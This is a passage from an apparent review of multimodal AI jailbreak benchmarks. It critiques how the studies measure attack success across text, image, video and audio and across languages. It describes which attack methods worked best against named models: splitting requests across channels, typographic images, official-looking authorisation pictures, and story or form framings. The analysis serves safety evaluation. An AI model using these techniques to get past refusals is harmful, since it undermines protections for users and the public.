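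Either the rates or the scores must be wrong, which affects the comparison at the top of the table. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro are tied at 0.78 in the printed scores, but the rates imply scores of about 0.69 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates also show Gemini 3 Pro giving more than twice as many harmful replies as Gemini 2.5 Pro on combined forms. That would be a notable step backwards between generations, but the table can't settle whether it happened.

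#### Differences between forms and between versions

The group averages hide large differences between individual forms. An earlier version of the paper, which tested six open models and four releases of Gemini 2.5, reported results for every combined form. The four forms below also include a clear recording of the key phrase and differ only in the visual part. The figures are conditional attack success rates in per cent.

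| Model | Generated image | Typographic image | Generated video | Typographic video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 | 28.4 | 51.0 | 20.9 | 29.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 50.5 | 52.2 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 33.1 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18.2 | 27.9 | 21.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.2 | 20.6 | 24.7 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.8 | 10.8 | 9.5 | 11.5 |

For the four open models, written words in an image were more dangerous than a generated picture. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the generated picture was more dangerous, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the choice made no difference. Video was no more dangerous than a still image for most models, and it was much safer for VITA-1.5. These results vary too much to assign "audio-visual input" a single level of risk.

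The same models also have different rates in the two versions of the paper. Averaged over the twelve combined forms, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's rate rises from 25.9% in the earlier version to 33.5% in the later one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rises from 26.9% to 36.8%. Google may have changed its model between the two versions. But Qwen's weights are public, so its change presumably comes from the evaluation, perhaps from new judging, a new comprehension check or fresh samples of the model's replies. Qwen's 7.6-point shift is larger than the 4.8-point gap between its paired and combined results in the later version.

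### Splitting a request and changing its channel

The most important limitation of the design is that the paired forms differ from the single ones in two ways. Part of the request moves to another channel, and the request is also split in two, with a typed question that refers to a phrase elsewhere. On average across the eleven models, the rate rises by 14.3 points from the single forms to the paired ones and by only 6.4 points when the benchmark adds the third channel, so about two-thirds of the total rise appears when the request is first split.

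The benchmark's cleanest comparison is between the single forms (text, image, video and audio), because each carries the whole request. The 2026 tables report these four only as an average, but MiniCPM-o's text-only result appears separately as the baseline for tests of safety training. If the single-form average weights all four equally, the average for the other three can be calculated from these two figures.

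| Form of the request to MiniCPM-o | C-ASR (%) | C-RR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Typed, whole | 15.6 | 66.5 |
| Image, video or audio alone, whole (average) | 18.3 | 62.4 |
| Typed question, phrase in a recording | 49.8 | 38.7 |
| Typed question, phrase in a typographic image | 62.3 | 28.3 |
| Typed question, phrase in both | 61.3 | 18.0 |

Moving the whole request out of text raised the rate by less than 3 points on average. Splitting the request raised it by 34 points with a recording and 47 with an image, and using both raised it no further than the image alone. For this model, splitting the request clearly matters far more than moving all of it out of text, although the 18.3% average could hide one weak channel and two strong ones.

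This doesn't prove that splitting alone is responsible. The model may fail because it has to combine information across channels, which would be a multimodal weakness, or because the typed question looks harmless on its own, which could happen in text too. Like MM-SafetyBench, Omni-SafetyBench lacks a control in which both parts of the split request are typed. It already has the key phrases and the questions, so adding this 25th form would take little work.

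### How much the scores depend on their weights

The 0.5 in the Safety-score and the 5 in the consistency score are chosen values. The 2026 paper doesn't test others, but its results allow a rough check.

With a weight of zero on refusals, the Safety-score is the share of understood inputs that did not produce a harmful reply. Nine of the eleven models would then average above 0.6, up from five in the published results, and some rankings would change. On inputs in a single form, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 gave harmful replies less often (16.7%) than Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (18.4%), but it has a lower score (0.66 against 0.68) because it refused less often. It is debatable whether that makes it less safe. An explicit refusal is some evidence that the model recognised the harm, as Pan and colleagues argue, but a user who gets a harmless answer instead is no worse off.

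Changing the 5 would not change how the models rank on consistency, but it would change how many pass a fixed threshold. The paper's headline finding is that only three models, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni, exceed 0.6 on both measures. If the 5 were a 3 instead, Gemini 3 Flash's consistency would be 0.71 and four models would pass. If it were a 10, Qwen3-Omni's consistency would be 0.38 and only two models would pass.

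A more basic problem is that the consistency score rewards uniform weakness. Unified-IO 2 has the highest consistency, 0.83, because it is unsafe in every form. A model with safety scores of 0.95 in half of the forms and 0.75 in the other half would have a consistency of only 0.61, although its worst form would be far safer than Unified-IO 2's best. Pan and colleagues plot the two scores together and label Unified-IO 2 "consistently risky", so they aren't misled, but anyone who quotes the consistency score alone could be.

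The lowest score among the 24 forms is a better single number for most purposes, because an attacker can choose the form. The lowest scores are 0.24 for Unified-IO 2, 0.19 for MiniCPM-o, 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.60 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Neither measure uses the main advantage of a parallel benchmark, which is that it can follow each request from one form to another. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 10% of requests in every form, so its consistency is close to perfect. If the same requests succeed every time, an attacker gains nothing by switching forms. But if a different 10% succeed in each form, independently, 92% of requests will succeed in at least one of the 24 forms. The published averages can't distinguish these two cases, although their risks are very different. Counting the requests that succeed in at least one form would need no new data, but a fair test should also count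 how many succeed in 24 tries as plain text.

### Other benchmarks with three or more modalities

Two omni-modal benchmarks put the same harmful requests to models in text, images, video and audio. Several other recent ones have different aims. *MCBench* describes its purpose as separate from testing refusals of explicit requests, and *Omni-UBench* (2026) covers the same four modalities but evaluates the filters that guard a model.

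#### Whole requests in every channel

*MUSE* also sent each of its 200 requests as a single message in every form the model accepts. It rendered the full text as an image, read it aloud, or combined the image and audio in a video. The table gives refusal rates in per cent, counting replies that avoid helping without openly declining as refusals.

| Model | Text | Image | Audio | Video with sound |
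|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 94 | 93 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97 | 97 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99 | 96 | 99 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93 | 96 | not accepted | not accepted |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 96 | 71 | not accepted | not accepted |

These results give little evidence that text is the safest channel. Three of the six models refused more often when the request came as an image than as text, and refusal rates for audio were within three points of those for text in all four models that accept audio. None of GPT-4o's valid replies to images fully complied, so it may not be an exception despite its 71% refusal rate, which doesn't count empty replies caused by a filter as refusals.

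Qwen2.5-Omni shows the clearest gap, refusing 99% of requests as text and 92% as video. It failed to refuse only about 2 of the 200 typed requests, so at most 2 can have changed from not refused as text to refused as video. If 2 did and 16 changed the other way, a split that uneven would happen by chance about 0.1% of the time. The cause is less clear, since a reply that isn't a refusal may be harmful, confused or empty.

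However, *MUSE* uses blunt requests from the text benchmarks AdvBench and JailbreakBench, which these models nearly always refuse, so a weaker tendency to refuse in one channel may not show. Omni-SafetyBench's seeds seem harder, because models gave harmful replies more often even to its single forms. A gap might appear in *MUSE* with less obvious requests.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) finds a larger difference. It tests assistants for wearable cameras, which receive first-person video along with a question that is either typed or spoken in a synthetic voice. Most models showed better understanding of safety when the question was typed, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was the only exception. VITA-1.5 and Baichuan 1.5 lost the most with speech, while the closed models lost less. The video stays the same and the question stays whole, so splitting can't explain the result. But the benchmark measures whether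 a model understands a safety issue, and some models may have understood the speech less well. The paper suggests that the audio processing may lose information.

#### Whole and split requests in one dataset

*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvBench-Omni, which presents each of the 520 requests in AdvBench in 11 forms. It also includes 500 harmless requests in the same forms, for a total of 11,220 items. The single-medium forms present the whole request as typed text, black words on a white slide, a video of such slides, or synthetic speech. The mixed forms split the request between media, as Omni-SafetyBench does.

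Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90% of the harmful requests when the whole request was in one medium, whichever medium that was. It refused less often when the question was typed but the key word was in a recording (83.7%), an image (78.9%) or a video (74.2%). MiniCPM-o refused only about half of these mixed requests. Omni-SafetyBench found the same pattern with different seeds and a different judge.

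Wang and colleagues argue that because the content stays the same, the drop comes purely from the interaction between modalities. They avoided generated pictures, which can drift from the original meaning, and compared the model's internal states for each form with those for the typed request. The mixed forms diverged somewhat in the middle layers but ended up about as similar to the typed request as the single forms were. This is good evidence that the meaning survived, but it doesn't isolate the effect of modality, because the typed request is whole and every mixed form is split.

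They also measured how differently the model represents harmful and harmless requests. Research on text models has found that a single direction in the model's internal space largely controls refusal. It can be estimated by subtracting the average internal state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. For whole requests, this direction was nearly the same in every channel, with cosine similarities to text of 0.97 for audio, 0.94 for images and 0.90 for video (1 would be identical). The difference between the two averages was 85% to 101% as large as in text for whole requests, but only 45% to 72% as large for the mixed forms.

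This fits the finding that, at least for this model, most of the protection against harmful requests remains when the whole request moves from text to another format. The smaller difference for mixed forms has two possible explanations. The model may fail to recognize harm when it has to combine channels. Or the typed questions may be similar for harmful and harmless requests, which would bring the averages closer together even if every part were text.

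*MMAligner* (2026) addresses a related objection with newer models. It reports that refusal dropped by 26% for GPT-5.4-mini and 22% for Gemini 3 Flash when text-only prompts were replaced with multimodal prompts of the same meaning. To check whether the multimodal prompts merely expressed the harmful intent less clearly, it had both models compare the two versions, and they judged the intent to be the same for 97% and 98% of the unsafe pairs. *MMAligner* concludes that the safety mechanism failed, not perception. The comparison does show that most of the prompts kept their meaning. But the models saw both versions, and the question directed them to the intent. They may not detect the same intent when given only the multimodal version and a question to answer.

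## Matched experiments with text and images

When a typed request and its multimodal version differ in several ways, a difference in their results is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues built MMJailBench, published in August 2026, to change one thing at a time. A team at Appen, a data-annotation company, took another approach. Its red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote 363 harmful scenarios by hand, each with a text-only version and one with an image. Neither study tests audio.

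### How MMJailBench is built

MMJailBench has one test for every combination of 272 intents, 6 framings, 5 kinds of picture and 2 carriers, for a total of 16,320 tests. All 16 models receive every test.

In the cake example, the intent is to get the lemon-cake recipe. The framing is the wording around that request, such as a short story, an academic analysis or a form with sections to complete. The picture might show a burning oven, a busy bakery, a pastry chef, the chef's identity card, or a letter authorising the release of the recipe. The carrier is the form in which the framed instruction arrives, either typed text or words in an image. Since every combination occurs, the two carriers are compared across the same intents, framings and pictures.

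The main set contains no plain requests, because all six framings are jailbreak techniques. It also contains no text-only prompts, because even typed instructions come with a picture. The carrier comparison therefore compares typed words with words shown in an image, and the model receives an image in both cases.

The table gives each model's average success rate in per cent. The other columns give the gap, in percentage points, between its highest and lowest rates when only the framing, the kind of picture or the carrier changes.

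| Model | Average rate | Framing | Picture | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 78.4 | 62.6 | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 72.2 | 51.8 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.9 | 79.0 | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 62.0 | 42.6 | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.5 | 90.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Step3-VL-10B | 53.4 | 72.2 | 4.8 | 10.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 51.6 | 57.2 | 9.6 | 19.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.1 | 88.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
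| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 47.8 | 80.2 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 42.6 | 70.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 4.6 | 50.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.8 | 44.3 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5 | 59.7 | 7.8 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.8 | 15.6 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.0 | 32.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.2 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

### Typed words and pictured words

Typed instructions succeeded more often than the same instructions shown in an image (figures in per cent).

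| Carrier | Misread | Attack success rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0.37 | 50.70 | 50.89 |
| In an image | 4.14 | 40.59 | 42.34 |

Misreadings, which include replies that only transcribe the image, cannot explain the average gap. Even if the models had given a harmful answer to every instruction they misread, the rate for images would be 44.7%, still below the rate for typed instructions. The gap appears in all 18 of the benchmark's harm topics, ranging from 5.8 to 12.5 points.

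Typed instructions were not more successful on every model, however. The carrier column in the first table gives the size of each model's gap but not its direction. Those gaps average 13.3 points, while the overall difference between the two carriers is only 10.1. The two figures would match if typed instructions had been more successful on every model, so some models must have complied more often with pictured instructions. The gaps for those models must add up to about 25 points. No single gap is that size, so there are at least two such models, and there could be as many as eight.

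LLaVA-OneVision, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash complied with typed instructions far more often than with instructions shown as images. LLaVA-OneVision complied with about 67% of typed instructions and 16% of those shown as images, Kimi with about 53% and 19%, and Gemini with about 47% and 13%. These rates are calculated from each model's average compliance rate and the gap between text and images. The three models account for about three-quarters of the overall difference. Across the other 13 models, compliance was only about 3 points higher on average for typed instructions.

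GPT-5's 3.6-point gap is large relative to its average rate of only about 2%. These figures imply a rate of about 3.9% through one carrier and 0.3% through the other, so more than nine-tenths of its failures came through one carrier. The published figures don't show which one.

Misreading might matter more for some models than on average. If one model had produced all the misreadings the judge flagged, it would have misread 66% of its pictured instructions. Even that would not fully explain LLaVA-OneVision's gap, which would require a misreading rate of about 76%. A model could also read the words correctly but follow a long template less closely when it is in an image, which would produce vaguer replies and lower scores.

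A lower rate for pictured instructions could also mean that models follow any instruction less readily when it appears in a picture, rather than that they recognise harm better in images. MMJailBench has no harmless requests to test this. In *MUSE*, Gemini 3 Flash also refused plain requests slightly more often as images than as text, which is some evidence that this model, at least, refuses more firmly when requests are pictured.

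### What the accompanying picture adds

Wang and colleagues also ran the tests without a picture and with three kinds of irrelevant picture. The table shows success rates as percentages and their differences from the no-picture rate in percentage points.

| Accompanying picture | Success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation document | 47.73 | +12.96 |
| Identity credential | 45.24 | +10.47 |
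| Work scene | 44.87 | +10.10 |
| Professional role | 43.60 | +8.83 |
| Dangerous scene | 43.22 | +8.45 |
| Blank | 36.96 | +2.19 |
| Random noise | 35.53 | +0.76 |
| Nature photograph | 35.49 | +0.72 |
| None | 34.77 | |

The content of the image seems to matter much more than its presence. In MMJ-Bench, by contrast, a blank image alone raised the average rate of older models by 17 points. Recent models may be less affected by the presence of an image, although the two benchmarks also use different requests and judges.

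The picture test appears to cover only four of the 16 models. The five rates for relevant pictures exactly match the averages for Step3-VL, Doubao, Gemma 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, not the averages for all 16. Wang and colleagues describe large gaps between relevant and irrelevant pictures for Step3-VL and Doubao and a smaller one for Gemma 3. Claude had a relatively high rate with no picture. The gain of 8 to 13 points therefore comes mostly from two or three models. Each rate pools thousands of replies, but more replies from the same four models would not show how other models behave.

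The choice of models also affects the paper's conclusion about authority. Authorisation documents were the most effective kind of picture for all four models in the test, which fits the suggestion that models give official-looking images too much weight. Among the other 12 models, they were the most effective for only four, and they were the least effective for GLM-4.1V and Gemini 3 Flash. Averaged over all 16 models, authorisation documents succeeded 46.7% of the time and dangerous scenes 45.3%. The difference was 1.4 points, compared with 4.5 for the four models in the test.

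### Framing had the largest effect

The average success rate was 64% for stories, 60% for forms to complete, 57% for academic analysis, 37% for code and 32% for the "safety paradox", which asks about harmful actions on the pretext of preventing them. Asking the model to play the role of a system had the lowest rate, at 23%.

The gap between the highest and lowest rates tends to be wider for factors with more options, because a larger set is more likely to contain extremes. For 14 of the 16 models, this gap is wider across intents than across framings, but there are 272 intents and only six framings. The standard deviation of the average rates is a fairer measure. It is 15.7 points across framings, 5.1 across carriers and 0.9 across the five kinds of relevant picture, so framing still has by far the largest effect of the three. LLaVA-OneVision is the only model whose rates have a wider range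 across carriers than across framings.

These figures depend on the framings that Wang and colleagues chose. Six equally persuasive templates would have produced a small framing effect, while one very ineffective template would have increased it. The experiment also included no plain request for comparison, so the results show that a story works better than role-playing a system, but not how much either adds to simply asking.

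A smaller version of the benchmark gives nearly the same results. With 1,500 tests per model, chosen to keep the same mix of factors, success rates differed from the full results by 0.8 points on average and 3.5 at most. A developer could therefore run fewer of the existing tests and use the time saved to add the missing plain requests and harmless controls.

### Inside Gemma 3

Wang and colleagues looked for an internal explanation of the authorisation-document effect in Gemma 3 12B. They compared the model's internal state just before it replied to prompts with a picture of a document and prompts with a picture of a dangerous scene. The two states grew further apart in later layers, most sharply at layer 42.

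They then used one set of examples to calculate the direction from the average state for dangerous scenes to the average state for documents, and tested it on another set. In every harm domain, the documents in the second set also lay further along this direction than the scenes. At the same layer, the model paid less attention to both the harm-related words and the image when the image was a document.

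The paper presents this as an internal explanation for the higher success rate. The second set of examples shows that the direction is not a quirk of the first set, but documents and dangerous scenes look very different, so any competent vision-language model should represent them differently. The direction might only distinguish documents from dangerous scenes and have no influence on refusal. Gemma complied 71.6% of the time with documents and 64.7% with dangerous scenes, so the outcome was probably the same with either picture for most requests.

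A more direct test would be to add the direction to the model's internal state while it views a dangerous scene and measure whether compliance rises. Comparing successful and refused requests that use the same kind of picture would also help. The published diagnostics include neither test.

### Scenarios written by people

The Appen project began with *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), for which 26 experienced red-teamers wrote the 363 pairs. The scenarios concern illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour.

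The two versions of a scenario share an attack strategy but don't always contain the same request. In one sample pair, the text version is a request for private information about a named celebrity, while the other version refers to "the person in this picture". A model must recognise a face to answer the second, and it may be unable to do that or may refuse, whatever the purpose of the request. In an example from the instructions to red-teamers, the text version is a request to argue for a false medical claim, while the image version is a request to describe a scene and look at a monitor. Such pairs are more closely matched than unrelated prompts, but less closely than the pairs in MMJailBench.

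The first round tested four models from 2024. Text-only prompts succeeded 35% of the time and prompts with images 31%. Van Doren and Ford had expected prompts with images to succeed more often. GPT-4o had the largest gap, with 30% for text and 8% with images. For Qwen VL Plus, prompts with images succeeded more often than text-only prompts, 45% to 32%.

Ford and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with the next generation of models and added Mexican Spanish as a second language. Two native speakers translated the scenarios and a third checked the translations. The models replied in the language of the prompt, and nine native speakers rated the replies in each language. This produced 52,272 ratings, from four models, two versions of 363 scenarios, two languages and nine raters per language. The table shows the percentage of ratings above 1 on the five-point harm scale.

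| Model | English, text only | English, with image | Spanish, text only | Spanish, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 55.4 | 45.5 | 33.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5 | 17.7 | 18.6 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Average | 28.8 | 26.7 | 23.1 | 22.0 |

Across both languages, the rate was 26.0% for text-only prompts and 24.4% for prompts with images. Pixtral Large in English accounted for most of the difference, and the statistical analysis found no credible overall effect of modality. The large gap for GPT-4o was gone in GPT-5.

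The paper also reports that success rates fell between generations in three of the four model families, but part of the fall comes from comparing English-only results for the older models with an average of English and Spanish results for the newer ones. The GPT rate falls from 19.2% to 14.7% on that comparison, but only to 18.1% in English alone. Using only English results also shrinks Pixtral's improvement from 21 points to 12 and slightly increases Qwen's, from 5 points to 7.

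### The mixed-effects model

The ratings are not 52,272 separate pieces of evidence. Some scenarios are easy for any model to refuse, and some raters see harm more readily than others. A mixed-effects model accounts for this by estimating a separate adjustment for each scenario and each rater. With *p* as the probability that a rating is above 1, Ford and colleagues fit a model of the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = F + u_{\text{scenario}} + v_{\text{rater}}$$

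Here *F* contains the effects of interest, including the model, the modality, the language and the type of attack. The adjustments *u* and *v* are centred on zero, and the authors estimate how widely each varies. They report most effects as odds ratios. The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and an odds ratio of 2 means one condition has twice the odds of another. They call an effect credible if its 95% interval excludes the value for no difference.

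The scenarios differ greatly in difficulty. Their adjustments have a standard deviation of 1.74, so a scenario one standard deviation easier than average has about 5.7 times the odds of success. If the average scenario succeeded 10% of the time, one that was a standard deviation easier would succeed about 39% of the time, and one that was a standard deviation harder about 2%. The odds ratio between the easier and harder scenarios is about 32, compared with 11.6 between Pixtral Large and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most and least vulnerable models. A different selection of scenarios could therefore change any of the headline rates considerably. But each scenario appears in both forms, so its difficulty affects both sides of the modality comparison.

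The analysis probably understates its uncertainty because it doesn't adjust for which reply was rated. Each model gave one reply to each version of a prompt, and nine people rated that reply. If the reply happened to be unusually harmful, all nine ratings would tend to be high, but the analysis would treat them as nearly independent. The ratings cover only 5,808 replies.

This may explain why Ford and colleagues find credible modality effects for all four models in Spanish, where the observed differences range from 1.5 to 2.6 points. A difference of 1.5 points is five or six replies out of 363. A term for each reply would be easy to add because the ratings and analysis scripts are public.

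### English and Spanish

Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English, with a rate of 50.5%, followed by Qwen Omni at 31.2%. In Spanish, Pixtral's rate fell to 32.0%, while Qwen's rose to 35.6%, making Qwen the most vulnerable. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single correction to the English scores could reproduce the Spanish ranking.

Different people rated the two languages, so the lower overall rate in Spanish may partly reflect more lenient raters. As the authors point out, though, equal leniency toward every model would not reverse their order. The exact order in Spanish is less certain. Qwen leads by 3.6 points, and if each reply counts once, the standard error of that difference could be as large as 2.5 points, though pairing by scenario would reduce it. Pixtral's 19-point excess in English disappears in Spanish, which is much stronger evidence that an English evaluation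 can mislead.

It is unclear why Pixtral's rate fell. The model may refuse more often in Spanish, or its Spanish replies may be less useful, which raters would score as less harmful. Having the same bilingual raters grade both sets of replies could at least separate a change in the model from a change in the raters.

#### The claim of separate mechanisms

Ford and colleagues claim to have found mechanistic evidence that safety training fails through separate pathways for language and for images. They report that attacks based on wording were less effective in Spanish than in English, while attacks based on harmful images were more effective. For example, the odds ratio for Spanish compared with English was 0.45 for role play and 1.58 for harmful images with harmless captions.

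Those ratios are relative to other attacks. The ratio for role play compares it with another text attack, adding distracting characters or words to a prompt. Role play had 3.2 times the odds of success of that attack in English and 1.5 times in Spanish, a ratio of about 0.45. The ratio for harmful images compares them with another image attack, text embedded in images. That ratio would rise if embedded text were less effective in Spanish than in English, even if harmful images worked no better. In absolute terms, prompts with images succeeded less often in Spanish (22.0%) than in English (26.7%).

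The label "harmful image" may also cover prompts that contain no image. The analysis includes the text-only versions, but its results list only three ways of combining text with an image and no category for prompts without one, so each text-only version seems to carry the label of the matching version with an image. If so, the ratio of 1.58 partly reflects the scenarios that red-teamers chose to illustrate with harmful images, not only the images themselves.

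Translation could produce the same pattern even without separate mechanisms. A role play depends on tone and phrasing, which translation may weaken, while a photograph needs no translation. Ford and colleagues reply that a cultural mismatch would weaken all attacks equally, but there is no reason to expect this when attacks depend on wording to different degrees. They acknowledge that prompts written natively in Spanish would give a clearer answer.

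The study's proposed explanation is that safety training teaches models to recognise the rhetoric of English jailbreaks. This explanation could also predict the opposite result. If recognition leads to refusal, the same rhetoric should work better in Spanish, where the model is less likely to recognise it, but in the study it worked worse.

Separate mechanisms remain possible, but the study can't confirm them because it used commercial interfaces and observed only the replies, which are compatible with many internal explanations. A stronger test would change one pathway, for instance by training a model to refuse role play, and check whether its response to harmful images stayed the same.

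The authors all work for Appen, which presents the earlier study as its own research on a promotional page, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*. The 2026 paper recommends testing by native-speaking red-teamers and annotators, which is close to Appen's business. This is a reason to check the claims with some care, and the public data make that possible.

#### Other languages

In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič translated harmful prompts into seven languages and presented each as typed text and as text in an image, with and without an added jailbreak prompt. Putting the text in an image raised attack success rates and lowered refusal rates, most of all in languages with less training data, such as Slovenian, Czech and Valencian.

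This conflicts with the average result in MMJailBench, but perhaps not with the results for individual models, at least two of which did worse when instructions were in images. *Beyond Words* also includes prompts without a jailbreak, whereas every instruction in MMJailBench uses one. Moving a jailbreak into an image may weaken it if it depends on elaborate wording, while a plain request would be less affected. Testing requests with and without a jailbreak, as both text and images and in several languages, would show whether this is right.

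### Why the studies rank GPT-5 and Claude differently

GPT-5 appears much safer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one study and less safe in the other.

| | MMJailBench | Ford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.17% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.96% | 11.3% |
| Counts as a success | Score of 4 or 5 | Rating of 2 to 5 |
| Grader | GPT-5 | Nine people per language |
| Requests | 272 intents in six fixed templates | 363 scenarios written by hand |
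| Images | In every test | In half of the tests |

The threshold is probably the cause, because changing it can reverse a ranking even when the replies stay the same. Suppose one model answers 100 cake requests with 20 partial hints that score 2 and 2 full recipes that score 5, and another gives 5 hints and 9 recipes. If every score above 1 counts, the rates are 22% and 14%, so the second model looks safer. If only scores of 4 and above count, the rates are 2% and 9%, and the first looks safer. The ranking changes because the low threshold measures how often a model says anything objectionable, and the high one measures how often it gives substantial help.

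However, the threshold does not seem to be enough here. Ford and colleagues selected nine of the Appen team's 12 English-speaking raters to match the Spanish panel in age and gender. Across all 12, 26.6% of ratings for GPT-5 and 19.1% of those for Claude were above 1, but only 5.5% and 4.4% were 4 or 5. Counting only ratings of 4 or 5 nearly closes the gap between GPT-5 and Claude but leaves the order unchanged, with Qwen Omni at 18.2% and Pixtral Large at 29.2%.

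The framings in MMJailBench probably explain more. Claude complied with 32% of the prompts framed as forms to complete and no more than 10% of those in any other framing. GPT-5 complied with 9% of the forms and under 2% of the rest. The form template accounts for more than half of the difference between the two models. The red-teamers' scenarios used a different mix of attacks, most often role play, and GPT-5 may be relatively weaker against those.

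Another possible cause is that GPT-5 graded its own replies in MMJailBench. Overall, its grades agreed closely with human experts' grades, with success rates 0.3 points apart, but Wang and colleagues don't report the agreement for each model. A small bias towards its own answers could matter because GPT-5's measured rate is 2%. Human graders from outside the project could check a few hundred of its replies.

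In Spanish, the two models are nearly tied, at 11.2% for GPT-5 and 11.4% for Claude, so GPT-5's worse result in the human study comes entirely from English.

The choice of raters also strongly affected the rates themselves. Reducing the English panel from 12 people to nine lowered Claude's rate from 19.1% to 11.3% and GPT-5's from 26.6% to 18.1%. The three people left out must have rated about 43% of Claude's replies and 52% of GPT-5's as at least mildly harmful. Claude's rate is lower than GPT-5's with either panel, but with all 12 raters both models would have higher rates than their predecessors, and the GPT family would appear to have worsened between generations instead of improving.

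## Requests that are harmful only in combination

A parallel benchmark starts from a request that is already harmful as text, so it misses requests that become harmful only when the model combines two inputs. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a walnut cake and types, "My guest can't eat nuts. Write her a note telling her to help herself." Each input is harmless alone, but in combination they request a note that could put the guest in hospital. A model could write that note even if it reliably refuses harmful text and harmful pictures.

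The user may not have noticed that the combination is harmful, so the best reply is often a warning. Most tests of this kind count a warning as a safe reply, so they partly measure whether a model notices hazards. Their requests differ from the split requests in Omni-SafetyBench, which come from a single sentence that was already harmful.

### SIUO and MSSBench

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced an early test, SIUO. Trials with GPT-4V suggested that a model needs three abilities to pass. In the cake example, it must connect the cake with the guest (integration), know that nuts can be dangerous to some people (knowledge), and foresee that she will eat a slice (reasoning). SIUO is small, with 168 handwritten examples by the count of Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *VLSBench*. Because the examples are meant to draw unsafe replies, a model that warned about everything would do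 well.

MSSBench, from *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024), deals with that problem by sending each query twice, once with a safe picture and once with an unsafe one. The cake message would appear with the walnut cake and then with a nut-free lemon cake. A model that ignores the picture gives the same reply both times and is right only once, so it scores 50%. The benchmark has 1,960 picture-query pairs, 1,200 for a chat assistant and 760 for an assistant that acts in a physical setting. *Multimodal Situational Safety* tested eight models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

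The scoring was less convincing than the design. *Think in Safety* (2025) found that the automatic grading marked some helpful replies to safe scenes as wrong because they also mentioned risks, including one that recommended a heavy-duty drill and told the user to put safety first. The study used three human annotators instead. A successor, *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), extends the paired design to longer conversations and adds text-only versions, for a total of 30,080 samples.

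### Harm given away by the text

Hu and colleagues argue that most image benchmarks can't test joint understanding because the typed message already states the harm. A model can refuse without looking at the picture. They call this visual safety information leakage. If *J* is a judge's verdict on a text *T* and an image *I*, an unsafe pair leaks when

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

To measure leakage, they had Llama Guard 3 Vision and GPT-4o each classify the pairs in four benchmarks, then the text alone. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each judge classified as harmful and, of those, the percentage whose text it also classified as harmful without the picture (calculated from the published rates).

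| Benchmark | Llama Guard: harmful pairs | Text alone also harmful | GPT-4o: harmful pairs | Text alone also harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench (FigStep's dataset) | 54.8 | 99.3 | 75.2 | 93.4 |
| JailBreakV, original requests | 65.4 | 99.4 | 89.6 | 96.0 |
| HarmBench, image subset | 30.9 | 97.1 | 56.4 | 92.3 |
| VLSafe | 91.4 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

A judge that barely uses pictures would also produce these figures. Hu and colleagues chose GPT-4o to score their own benchmark because it performs better when the text doesn't reveal the harm. Llama Guard classified only 31% of the HarmBench pairs as harmful, although the subset is meant to test harmful requests. The pairs it classified as safe may be the ones in which the picture matters. For that subset, the test establishes leakage in 30% of all pairs with Llama Guard as the judge, or 52% with GPT-4o.

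FigStep's typed instruction is harmless, but Llama Guard classified more than half of the SafeBench texts as harmful, so Hu and colleagues seem to have typed the original requests as well. If so, their result applies to SafeBench in that form and not to the FigStep attack. They acknowledge that MM-SafetyBench, which moves a key phrase into the picture, has less leakage.

The argument still holds for benchmarks that state the whole request in text. A low attack success rate on one of them shows that a model still refuses when a picture is added, but it is weak evidence that the model understood the picture. The argument also explains why safety training on text alone did about as well as training with pictures on these benchmarks, but worse on VLSBench.

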